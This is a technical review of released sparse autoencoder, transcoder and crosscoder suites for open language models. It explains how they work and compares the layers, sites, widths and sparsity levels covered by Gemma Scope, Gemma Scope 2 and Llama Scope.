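# Coverage and gaps in released sparse autoencoder suites for open language models

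## What a sparse autoencoder suite contains and how its coverage is described

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can try to interpret. Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of computing, so some groups publish collections of them, called suites, for others to use. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). *Llama Scope* (2024) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are open, so anyone can download the weights, run the model and record its internal activity. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude. Suites differ considerably in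 how much of a model they cover, which determines what outside researchers can investigate on each model.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

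$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Each part adds its output to the running vector, called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in this computation are called activations.

Individual MLP neurons are usually hard to interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

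The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model tracks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the features then cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must serve several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but the interference has little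 effect if two features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues used small networks and synthetic data, and said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models with monosemantic neurons, but because of arguments like this one, they switched to analyzing trained models.

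### Encoder, decoder and loss

If features are directions, and only a few are present on any token, one can try to find a large set of directions such that every activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. An SAE does this with two matrices. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, for an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

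The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the $M$ entries is a latent, the whole set is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. Lieberum and colleagues say "latent" to reserve "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both, which can mislead because a trained latent may not match anything the model uses.

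Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f),$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on activity, with $\lambda$ as the price. Without the penalty, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an SAE could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything. In the early SAEs $S$ was the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 norm). In Gemma Scope it is the number of non-zero latents. The average of that number over many tokens is L0, the standard measure of how sparse a dictionary is.

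The function $\sigma$ helps enforce sparsity, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative entries to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to shrink small positive ones. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$ and the L1 penalty is unnecessary. JumpReLU zeroes every entry below a threshold, which is learned separately for each latent.

An L1 penalty depends on how strongly latents activate as well as whether they do, so it shrinks activations that ought to be strong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) introduced TopK for language models partly for this reason, and *Llama Scope* follows it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains JumpReLU autoencoders by penalising L0 directly, with a substitute gradient because a step function's slope is flat. It reports better reconstruction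 than TopK at equal sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, but human raters found latents from the two kinds about equally interpretable. In a suite's specification, an L0 of 50 means that a TopK dictionary uses 50 latents on every token, while a JumpReLU dictionary may use 20 on one token and 90 on the next.

A small case makes the arithmetic visible. Take $x = (2.1,\ 1.0,\ 0.9,\ 1.0)$ and a dictionary of width 8. Latents 1 to 4 point along the four axes, so that $d_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and so on, and the other four are

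$$d_5 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad d_6 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad d_7 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad d_8 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with a bias of −1.1 on latents 1 to 4 and −0.5 on latents 5 to 8, and no decoder bias. Before $\sigma$, the eight entries are

$$(1.0,\ -0.1,\ -0.2,\ -0.1,\ 2.0,\ 0.1,\ 0.0,\ 0.1).$$

TopK with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.3 both keep latents 1 and 5. The decoder returns $1.0\,d_1 + 2.0\,d_5 = (2, 1, 1, 1)$, with a squared error of 0.02. Plain ReLU would also keep latents 6 and 8 active at 0.1, and the four latents together rebuild $x$ exactly. Under an L0 penalty, the loss is $0.02 + 2\lambda$ with two latents and $4\lambda$ with four, so the sparser version has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.01. A person then tries to interpret "latent 1 at strength 1, latent 5 at strength 2" with the help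 of other texts on which those latents are active.

### Measuring how good a dictionary is

Two numbers accompany most releases. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation: 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. If the average activation in the example were (1, 1, 1, 1), guessing it would cost 1.22, and the ratio would be 0.02 / 1.22, or about 0.016. (The published figures take both errors over many tokens.)

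The other number, delta loss, measures how much worse the model predicts the next token in ordinary text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation and the later layers run on it. Lieberum and colleagues treat this as their main measure. They found that FVU was roughly equal wherever in a layer they read the activations, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Their explanation is that everything later layers receive passes through the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention output is a small addition to it, so even a large error in that output does little damage. Delta losses are therefore not comparable between different kinds of reading point.

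Delta loss also needs a baseline for comparison. Some papers report the share of loss recovered relative to setting the activation to zero, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. An SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this measure. By their preferred comparison, GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

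Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would be useless. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, still found no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

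### Transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Newer suites also include several related kinds of dictionaries designed to describe the computation, or structure that spans layers.

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one point | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of one layer's MLP | That MLP's output |
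| Skip transcoder | The input of one layer's MLP | That MLP's output, from the latents plus a linear map of the input |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or several models | All of those activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The residual stream, with each latent reading at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, except that its error term compares the output with $\text{MLP}(x)$ instead of with $x$. This makes it easier to trace how latents in different layers affect each other. The direct contribution of a latent $i$ in one layer to a latent $j$ in a later one is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ on the current text, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_j$ the encoder direction of latent $j$. The factor $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on weights, so it is the same for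 every input. SAEs on either side of an MLP have no such fixed factor between their latents, because the MLP's response changes with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder latents are interpretable. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, they judged 50 random latents from each kind of dictionary and found 41 of the transcoder's interpretable against 38 of the SAE's. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that transcoders are less interpretable.

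Skip transcoders add a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output. This term captures the part of the MLP's computation that is close to linear, and the latents capture the rest. McDougall and colleagues got a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) this way at a given L0. The computation that goes through the skip matrix has no latents to inspect.

Crosscoders address the duplication that arises when each layer has its own SAE, where a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers can appear as ten unlinked latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs at each layer would need 13 latents to represent this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. The encoder sums contributions from every layer,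 $f = \text{ReLU}(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's activation from the shared $f$. In the "weakly causal" version, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, so information from later layers can't be used to reconstruct earlier activations.

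A CLT combines the two ideas. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ now stands for the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. Putting these reconstructions in place of all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues matched the original's top next token on half of a set of test prompts. They use it to draw attribution graphs, which map how latents influenced one another and finally the output on a single prompt, with extra nodes for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

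Two suites that both "support circuit tracing" may not support the same conclusions. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour but misrepresented how the model produced it, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this error. In real language models, CLTs and single-layer transcoders also sometimes implied sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour, though this evidence is preliminary.

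### The six axes of coverage

A release can be complete or partial in six respects: the model sizes, layers, sites, dictionary widths and sparsity levels it includes, and whether it covers the base model, the instruction-tuned model or both.

Coverage by model size describes which members of a model family have dictionaries. Within one model, a release is layer-complete at a site if it has a dictionary for every layer there. Many releases cover only a few layers, and for these relative depth matters, which is a layer's position as a share of the total. For their mid-network comparisons, Lieberum and colleagues use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Layers are counted from zero, so these are the 13th of 26 and the 21st of 42, both halfway through the model. Gao and colleagues use different relative depths for their two models, taking activations five-sixths of the way through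 GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small.

A site is the place within a layer from which the SAE takes its activations. The three standard sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. These labels can be ambiguous, since "MLP SAE" could describe an SAE trained on the neurons inside the MLP, as Bricken and colleagues did, or one trained on the MLP's output, as Lieberum and colleagues did.

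Width runs from about 16,000 latents to a million or more in current releases. The number of latents in use can be lower, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, while 7% died in their largest SAE with them. Wider dictionaries also tend to split one broad latent into several narrow ones, so additional latents do not always represent new concepts. A suite may offer one or several sparsity levels (L0) for each combination of layer, site and width. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs if each sparsity level is counted separately and more than 400 otherwise.

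Finally, a base model has only gone through pretraining, while its instruction-tuned version has been trained further to follow instructions and chat. A lack of SAEs for the tuned version may be the least serious gap. When Lieberum and colleagues used base-model SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the tuned model, though FVU looked worse. They guess that tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If they are right, base-model SAEs miss little by the usual measures, but what they miss includes the chat-specific features that someone studying chat behaviour would want to see.

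The number of dictionaries needed for full coverage is the product of the options on each axis. A model with 40 layers and three sites per layer has 120 places to read activations. Two widths and two sparsity levels make 480 dictionaries, and covering the instruction-tuned version as well makes 960, for one size of model. No release covers these combinations evenly, and a short description tends to quote the best value on each axis. For example, Gemma Scope covers all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and has dictionaries of about a million latents, but those dictionaries cover only the residual stream at three layers.

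## What Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover

Google DeepMind has released two suites for its open models. Gemma Scope (August 2024) is for Gemma 2, which comes in sizes of about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) is for Gemma 3, whose five sizes run from 270 million parameters (270M) to 27B. Coverage differs most for the largest models. Gemma Scope has SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B, while Gemma Scope 2 has them for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

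### Gemma Scope

The table shows the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained. The numbers in the last three columns are layers, counted from zero.

| Model | Width | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16k, 64k | all | all | all |
| | 32k, 128k, 256k, 512k | 12 | none | none |
| | 1M | 5, 12, 19 | none | none |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16k, 128k | all | all | all |
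| | 32k, 64k, 256k, 512k | 20 | none | none |
| | 1M | 9, 20, 31 | none | none |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 128k | 10, 22, 34 | none | none |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | 16k, 128k | 9, 20, 31 | none | none |

Gemma Scope contains 431 SAEs, counting those that differ only in sparsity as one. Of these, 408 cover the 2B and 9B base models, at every layer, all three sites and two widths. The 27B model has only three SAEs, and the same coverage would have required 276. Lieberum and colleagues thought a comprehensive suite was essential for circuit analysis, which follows a computation from layer to layer. Only the two smaller models have one.

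The suite also has one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of the 2B base model at a width of 16k. It has none for the 9B or 27B models.

The partial rows are still useful for comparing model sizes, because their layers are at matching relative depths. Layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B are about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, as are layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B and layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B. The widths match less well, since the 27B has only 128k SAEs and the 2B has that width only at layer 12. All three sizes therefore have SAEs of the same width at only one site, the residual stream about halfway through the model.

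Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of intermediate widths at layer 12 of the 2B and layer 20 of the 9B so that others could study how latents split as a dictionary grows. The widths in this series double from 16k to 512k, and all use the same sparsity penalties. The 1M dictionaries are not part of the series because they were trained with a different range of penalties. They were also trained on more data, with 16 billion tokens compared to 4 billion for the 16k SAEs and 8 billion for the rest.

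Each combination in the table comes at several sparsity levels, but their L0 values are irregular because Lieberum and colleagues set the penalty λ on active latents and let training determine L0. In *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository of residual-stream SAEs for the 2B model, Google labels the SAEs with average L0 closest to 100 as "canonical" and describes them as reasonably useful for most tasks. At layer 12 and a width of 256k, the available L0 values include 11, 21, 36, 121 and 243. The values differ at other layers and widths, so researchers can hold L0 only roughly constant across layers.

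The attention part of a layer has several heads, which work in parallel, and a final linear map that combines their results. In both Gemma suites, "attention output" means the activations before that map, with the outputs of all heads joined into one vector. To find what a latent at this site adds to the residual stream, one therefore has to multiply its decoder direction by the map.

### Gemma Scope 2

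McDougall and colleagues followed the same plan for all five sizes of Gemma 3, training a small set of dictionaries at every layer and a larger set at four layers.

| Kind | Layers | Widths | Target L0 | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, all three sites | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | all five |
| SAE, all three sites | four | 16k, 64k, 256k (and 1M on the residual stream) | 10, 50, 150 | all five |
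| Transcoder | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | all five |
| Transcoder | four | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 | all five |
| Crosscoder | the same four, jointly | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1M | 50, 150 | all five |
| CLT | all, jointly | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 | 270M and 1B |

The transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) come in versions with and without a skip connection. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of every item for the instruction-tuned model of the same size. The four layers lie about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

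| Gemma 3 model | Total layers | Layers with the richer set |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 5, 9, 12, 15 |
| 1B | 26 | 7, 13, 17, 22 |
| 4B | 34 | 9, 17, 22, 29 |
| 12B | 48 | 12, 24, 31, 41 |
| 27B | 62 | 16, 31, 40, 53 |

Suppose a researcher is studying how a chat model represents a request it is about to refuse, and earlier tests point to a layer 40% of the way through the network. In Gemma 2 27B, that is around layer 18. Gemma Scope covers no layers between 10 and 22 in that model, and it doesn't cover the instruction-tuned version at all. In Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding layer is about 25, where Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs at all three sites and a transcoder, each in two widths, for both the base and instruction-tuned models. Layer 31, halfway through the network, also has a 64k dictionary, a 1M dictionary for the residual stream, and three sparsity levels.

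That last difference matters because most of the settings Google recommends exist at only four layers. Google's model card for the instruction-tuned 4B dictionaries, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, advises most users to choose a width of 64k or 256k and a "medium" L0, between 30 and 60. The grid that covers every layer has no 64k dictionaries and no medium L0. In the 27B, someone who follows this advice will find no dictionaries in the first 16 layers, in the 14 layers between 16 and 31, or in the last eight. These gaps may matter less than they seem to, because the 256k width exists at every layer and an L0 of 100 was close to Google's default for the earlier suite.

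These files are labeled slightly differently online. A width of 256k is 262,144 latents, which appears as 262k on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent and the texts that activate it. File names give the target L0 in words such as "small" and "medium", and the exact value is in a configuration file beside each dictionary.

Most of the released latents also have no published examples to read. The SAEs in the coverage table add up to roughly 1.4 billion latents across the ten models (five sizes, base and tuned), though many must be near-duplicates from SAEs that differ only in sparsity. In early 2026, Neuronpedia had pages for somewhat more than 64 million, or less than 5%. For the rest, researchers have to run text through the model and collect examples themselves.

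### What the second suite repaired and what it left open

Coverage grew most at the 27B size, where the base model went from three SAEs in Gemma Scope to 372 in Gemma Scope 2's all-layer grid, not counting sparsity levels separately. The new suite also extends transcoders from one model size to all five, and coverage of instruction-tuned models from three layers of the 9B to everything in the suite. Model sizes are easier to compare too, because every model in Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs with the same widths and target L0s at the same relative depths, while Gemma Scope had one such match.

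Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite as "Full coverage at scale" and argued that some behaviour appears only in large models. Its example was C2S Scale, a 27B model that helped find a possible new pathway for cancer therapy. According to the announcement, the suite was not trained on that model, so the example illustrates why researchers might want dictionaries for a 27B model and is not a result obtained with these ones. "Full coverage" is a fair description of the layers and sites, but too generous for the widths, sparsity levels and multi-layer dictionaries.

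The clearest gap is the lack of CLTs for models larger than 1B. A CLT needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, or 351 decoders for the 26 layers of the 1B, 595 for the 34 layers of the 4B and 1,953 for the 62 layers of the 27B. Each decoder is also larger in a larger model because the activation vectors are longer. McDougall and colleagues describe the quadratic growth in the number of decoders as a main engineering difficulty, and it is probably the reason for the gap.

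The documentation is inconsistent about whether a CLT exists for the 4B model. The 4B model card lists a folder of CLTs in its repository, but the card's opening paragraph and the technical paper both limit CLTs to the 270M and 1B models. The card also describes one of its folders as holding SAEs for the 270M model. Most likely, Google reused one text for all the cards and there is no 4B CLT. Anyone planning work that depends on one can check the repository's files first.

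Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders cover all five Gemma 3 sizes, but only four layers of each model. In the 27B model, a crosscoder can link a concept at layer 16 with the same concept at layer 31, but it doesn't cover the 14 layers between them. Those layers have their own SAEs and transcoders, but users must match their latents by other means.

Dictionaries with a million latents also remain rare. Each model has them at only four layers and only on the residual stream, so they can't be used to study the MLP or attention outputs of any Gemma model at that width. Researchers interested in how dictionaries change with width may prefer Gemma Scope, because it includes every doubling from 16k to 512k, while widths in Gemma Scope 2 increase by factors of four. Gemma Scope also offers more sparsity levels at some layers.

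Neither suite covers a model larger than 27B, because neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma 3 includes one. In August 2026, Google's documentation still presented Gemma Scope 2 as the current suite. Dictionaries for the newer Gemma 4 have come from developers outside Google. For example, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers the residual stream of one small model.

### How the training recipes differ

Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 both use JumpReLU SAEs, the same learning rate and a batch size of 4,096 activations. Both also rescale activations to a standard average size before training, because raw sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a penalty that suits one layer would be far too strong or too weak at another. Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs were trained on activations from text like the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the generation before the models it covers, while Gemma Scope 2's were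 trained on activations from text like Gemma 3's own pretraining data.

The regular L0 values in Gemma Scope 2 come from a new penalty. McDougall and colleagues replaced the term $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$ with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\bigr)^2,$$

where $L_0^\star$ is the number of active latents they want. The old penalty always pushed towards fewer latents and left the reconstruction error to push back. The new one is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. With a target of 100, an activation that uses 120 latents pays the same penalty as one that uses 80. This is what makes it possible to ask for an L0 of 100 at every layer of every model and get something close to it.

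McDougall and colleagues added another penalty on latents that are active very often. The Gemma Scope SAEs have a cluster of these, and latents that respond to a large share of all tokens are hard to interpret. In a test on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

**Matryoshka training** is the change with the most bearing on what the latents mean. It takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE must also do so with the first part of the dictionary alone, for several sizes of "first part". In its usual form the reconstruction error becomes a sum

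$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

It addresses a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" along a direction $a$ and "dog" along a direction $d$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that a text about dogs has the activation $a + d$. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with an "animal" latent and a "dog" latent, or equally well with a single latent that points along $a + d$. Under a plain L0 penalty, the single latent adds λ to the loss and the pair adds 2λ, so training favours the single latent. The "animal" latent then activates on cats and horses but not on dogs, so someone who uses it to detect animals will miss the dogs.

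Now suppose the "animal" latent comes first in the dictionary and must also reconstruct activations by itself. On dogs, this adds an error of $\lVert a + d\rVert^2 = 2$ if the latent is inactive, but only $\lVert d\rVert^2 = 1$ if it is active. The totals are $2 + \lambda$ for the single latent and $1 + 2\lambda$ for the pair, so the pair has the lower total when $\lambda < 1$. General latents therefore tend to stay active across their whole range, and specialised ones come later in the dictionary.

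It is less clear how well this worked in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues found that, for the 1B model's residual stream, earlier latents are active considerably more often than later ones, though the order is not strict. This confirms that training arranged the dictionary as intended, but it does not measure absorption. They leave open whether Matryoshka SAEs help with the related problem of latents splitting in wider dictionaries. Users of the older models can make their own comparison, since *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides SAEs of this type for Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

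The two suites also differ in how their chat-model SAEs were trained. Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in chat formatting markers and trained new SAEs on the tuned 9B model's activations on these documents. McDougall and colleagues had each Gemma model answer prompts that people had written to chatbots, taken from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on the results, so these SAEs were trained on the model's behavior as an assistant.

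Starting from the base model's SAE also keeps the two dictionaries aligned, so one can compare a latent in the base version with its counterpart in the tuned version. McDougall and colleagues justify the shortcut with earlier findings that most latents carry over. However, a dictionary that starts with base-model latents may be slow to learn chat-specific concepts, so it would be worth comparing a few of these SAEs with ones trained from scratch.

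The multi-layer dictionaries also start from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining SAEs from different layers produced many copies of the same concept, so McDougall and colleagues selected latents layer by layer, excluding the most similar ones in later layers each time they picked one. They then started training with a high L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points. McDougall and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already good approximations, but it could also mean that training did not move far from where it began.

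Finally, a select few SAEs had a short extra round of training on the model's predictions. The loss for this round is

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The factor α keeps the two terms equally large, so that β sets their relative weight. At β = 1 they count the same. The aim is to favour latents that the model actually uses for its predictions over latents that merely help to rebuild the vector.

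### Published quality results

Most of the published results are curves of reconstruction quality against L0, with few exact figures. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists figures for one Gemma Scope SAE, the 16k residual-stream dictionary halfway through the 2B model. Using the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's average prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. This delta loss of 0.11 means about 12% higher perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The share of loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 99%, but this is relative to a baseline that is very easy to beat, the loss of 12.44 when the activation is knocked out.

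A 16k SAE three-quarters of the way through Gemma 2 9B does about as well as the one in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia reports KL divergences of 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. Two SAEs at different relative depths are weak evidence of whether quality holds up as models grow.

Lieberum and colleagues also compared how well their SAEs perform on different kinds of text. Delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a collection of multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is due to the training text being mostly English. Failing to find a clear latent for a concept in Finnish is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 2 doesn't represent that concept.

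Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle of the 9B model, it is close to zero for the first few tokens and then rises quickly. For attention outputs it is roughly flat after 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because attention has more to do when there is a lot of earlier text, whereas MLPs mostly handle local patterns such as short phrases. An SAE with very low error on five-word prompts may have noticeably higher error on a long document.

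When Lieberum and colleagues inserted base-model SAEs into the tuned 9B model, the loss on the user's side of a conversation sometimes went down. They attribute this to chat training, which teaches a model to write good answers but doesn't reward it for staying good at predicting what users type. A reconstruction that loses some of the effects of chat training can therefore predict user text better, so a low delta loss on this text does not show that the SAE is faithful to the tuned model.

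At equal L0, the transcoders for the 2B model raised its loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model. Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including the different design of Gemma's MLPs, a larger benefit of JumpReLU for SAEs than for transcoders, and mistakes in either team's code. Gemma Scope 2 doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because McDougall and colleagues did not repeat the comparison. Repeating it would be useful, since the newer suite relies on transcoders for circuit analysis in all its larger models.

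McDougall and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters to judge whether latents are interpretable. They gave the model some texts that activate a latent and some that don't, and had it write an explanation. They then gave it the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and it had to pick out the ones that activate the latent. In the 1B model, frequently active latents scored slightly lower than rare ones. Wider dictionaries and higher L0s gave better reconstructions without much effect on the scores, which supports Google's advice to avoid the narrowest and sparsest SAEs.

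These scores and the main plots of reconstruction quality are for the residual stream of the 1B model. The strongest reason to use Gemma Scope 2 is that it covers the 27B model, but there is much less published evidence of quality for that model. Anyone who plans to rely on a 27B dictionary should first measure its delta loss and FVU on the kind of text they mean to study.

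## What Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and smaller releases cover

Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope are the two main suites for models outside Google's Gemma family. Llama Scope covers all three sites in every layer of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, but only the residual stream. Individual researchers and small groups have added dictionaries for other open models, often for only one or a few layers.

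### Llama Scope

Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan University released *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, in October 2024. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP, each in two widths, 32k and 128k. The paper calls all 256 dictionaries SAEs, but 64 are transcoders. At the time, Gemma Scope had transcoders only for Gemma 2 2B, so Llama Scope allowed circuit analysis on a model about four times larger.

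Llama Scope covers only the 8B version of Llama 3.1, not the 70B or 405B. It offers one sparsity level, an L0 of about 50, and no widths between 32k and 128k. Its attention SAEs are trained on the output of the whole attention layer, while those in Google's two Gemma suites are trained on the activations before that layer's final linear map. Llama Scope's attention latents therefore already correspond to directions in the residual stream.

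Llama Scope trains its SAEs with a modified TopK. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the latents with the largest activations, but these are sure to contribute most to the reconstruction only if all decoder directions have the same length. For example, a latent with an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1.5. A latent with an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 contributes a vector of length 2, but ranks lower. Earlier TopK SAEs avoided this problem by rescaling every direction to length 1 after each training step. Llama Scope instead ranks latents by activation times length. This did much better than the team's reimplementation of the older method, but they suspect a bug in the reimplementation, so it's unclear how much the change helps.

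He and colleagues also start training with 4,096 active latents and reduce the number to 50 over the first 10% of steps. In a run without this schedule, the latents did not begin to activate until about a third of the way through training, though the final error was the same. After training, they replace the TopK rule with a threshold, set so that 50 latents are active on average. The released SAEs work like JumpReLU SAEs, so whether a latent is active no longer depends on how strong the others are.

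The training text comes from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, cut into passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Storing activations in advance would have taken about 2 terabytes of fast disk space, so He and colleagues generated them during training, which meant recomputing the same activations for each width. They say a single NVIDIA A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size with this method, which helps explain how a university group could produce a complete suite.

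*Llama Scope* measures quality on 50 million tokens of held-out text. For the residual-stream SAEs at layers 7, 15 and 23, explained variance is roughly 65% to 75%. The paper defines this as one minus the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. The usual measure, FVU, divides the squared error by the squared distance from the average activation, which is smaller over many tokens. In the four-number example from the first section, the squared error is 0.3% of the squared length but 1.6% of the squared distance from the average. Llama Scope's figures are therefore higher than they would be under the usual definition.

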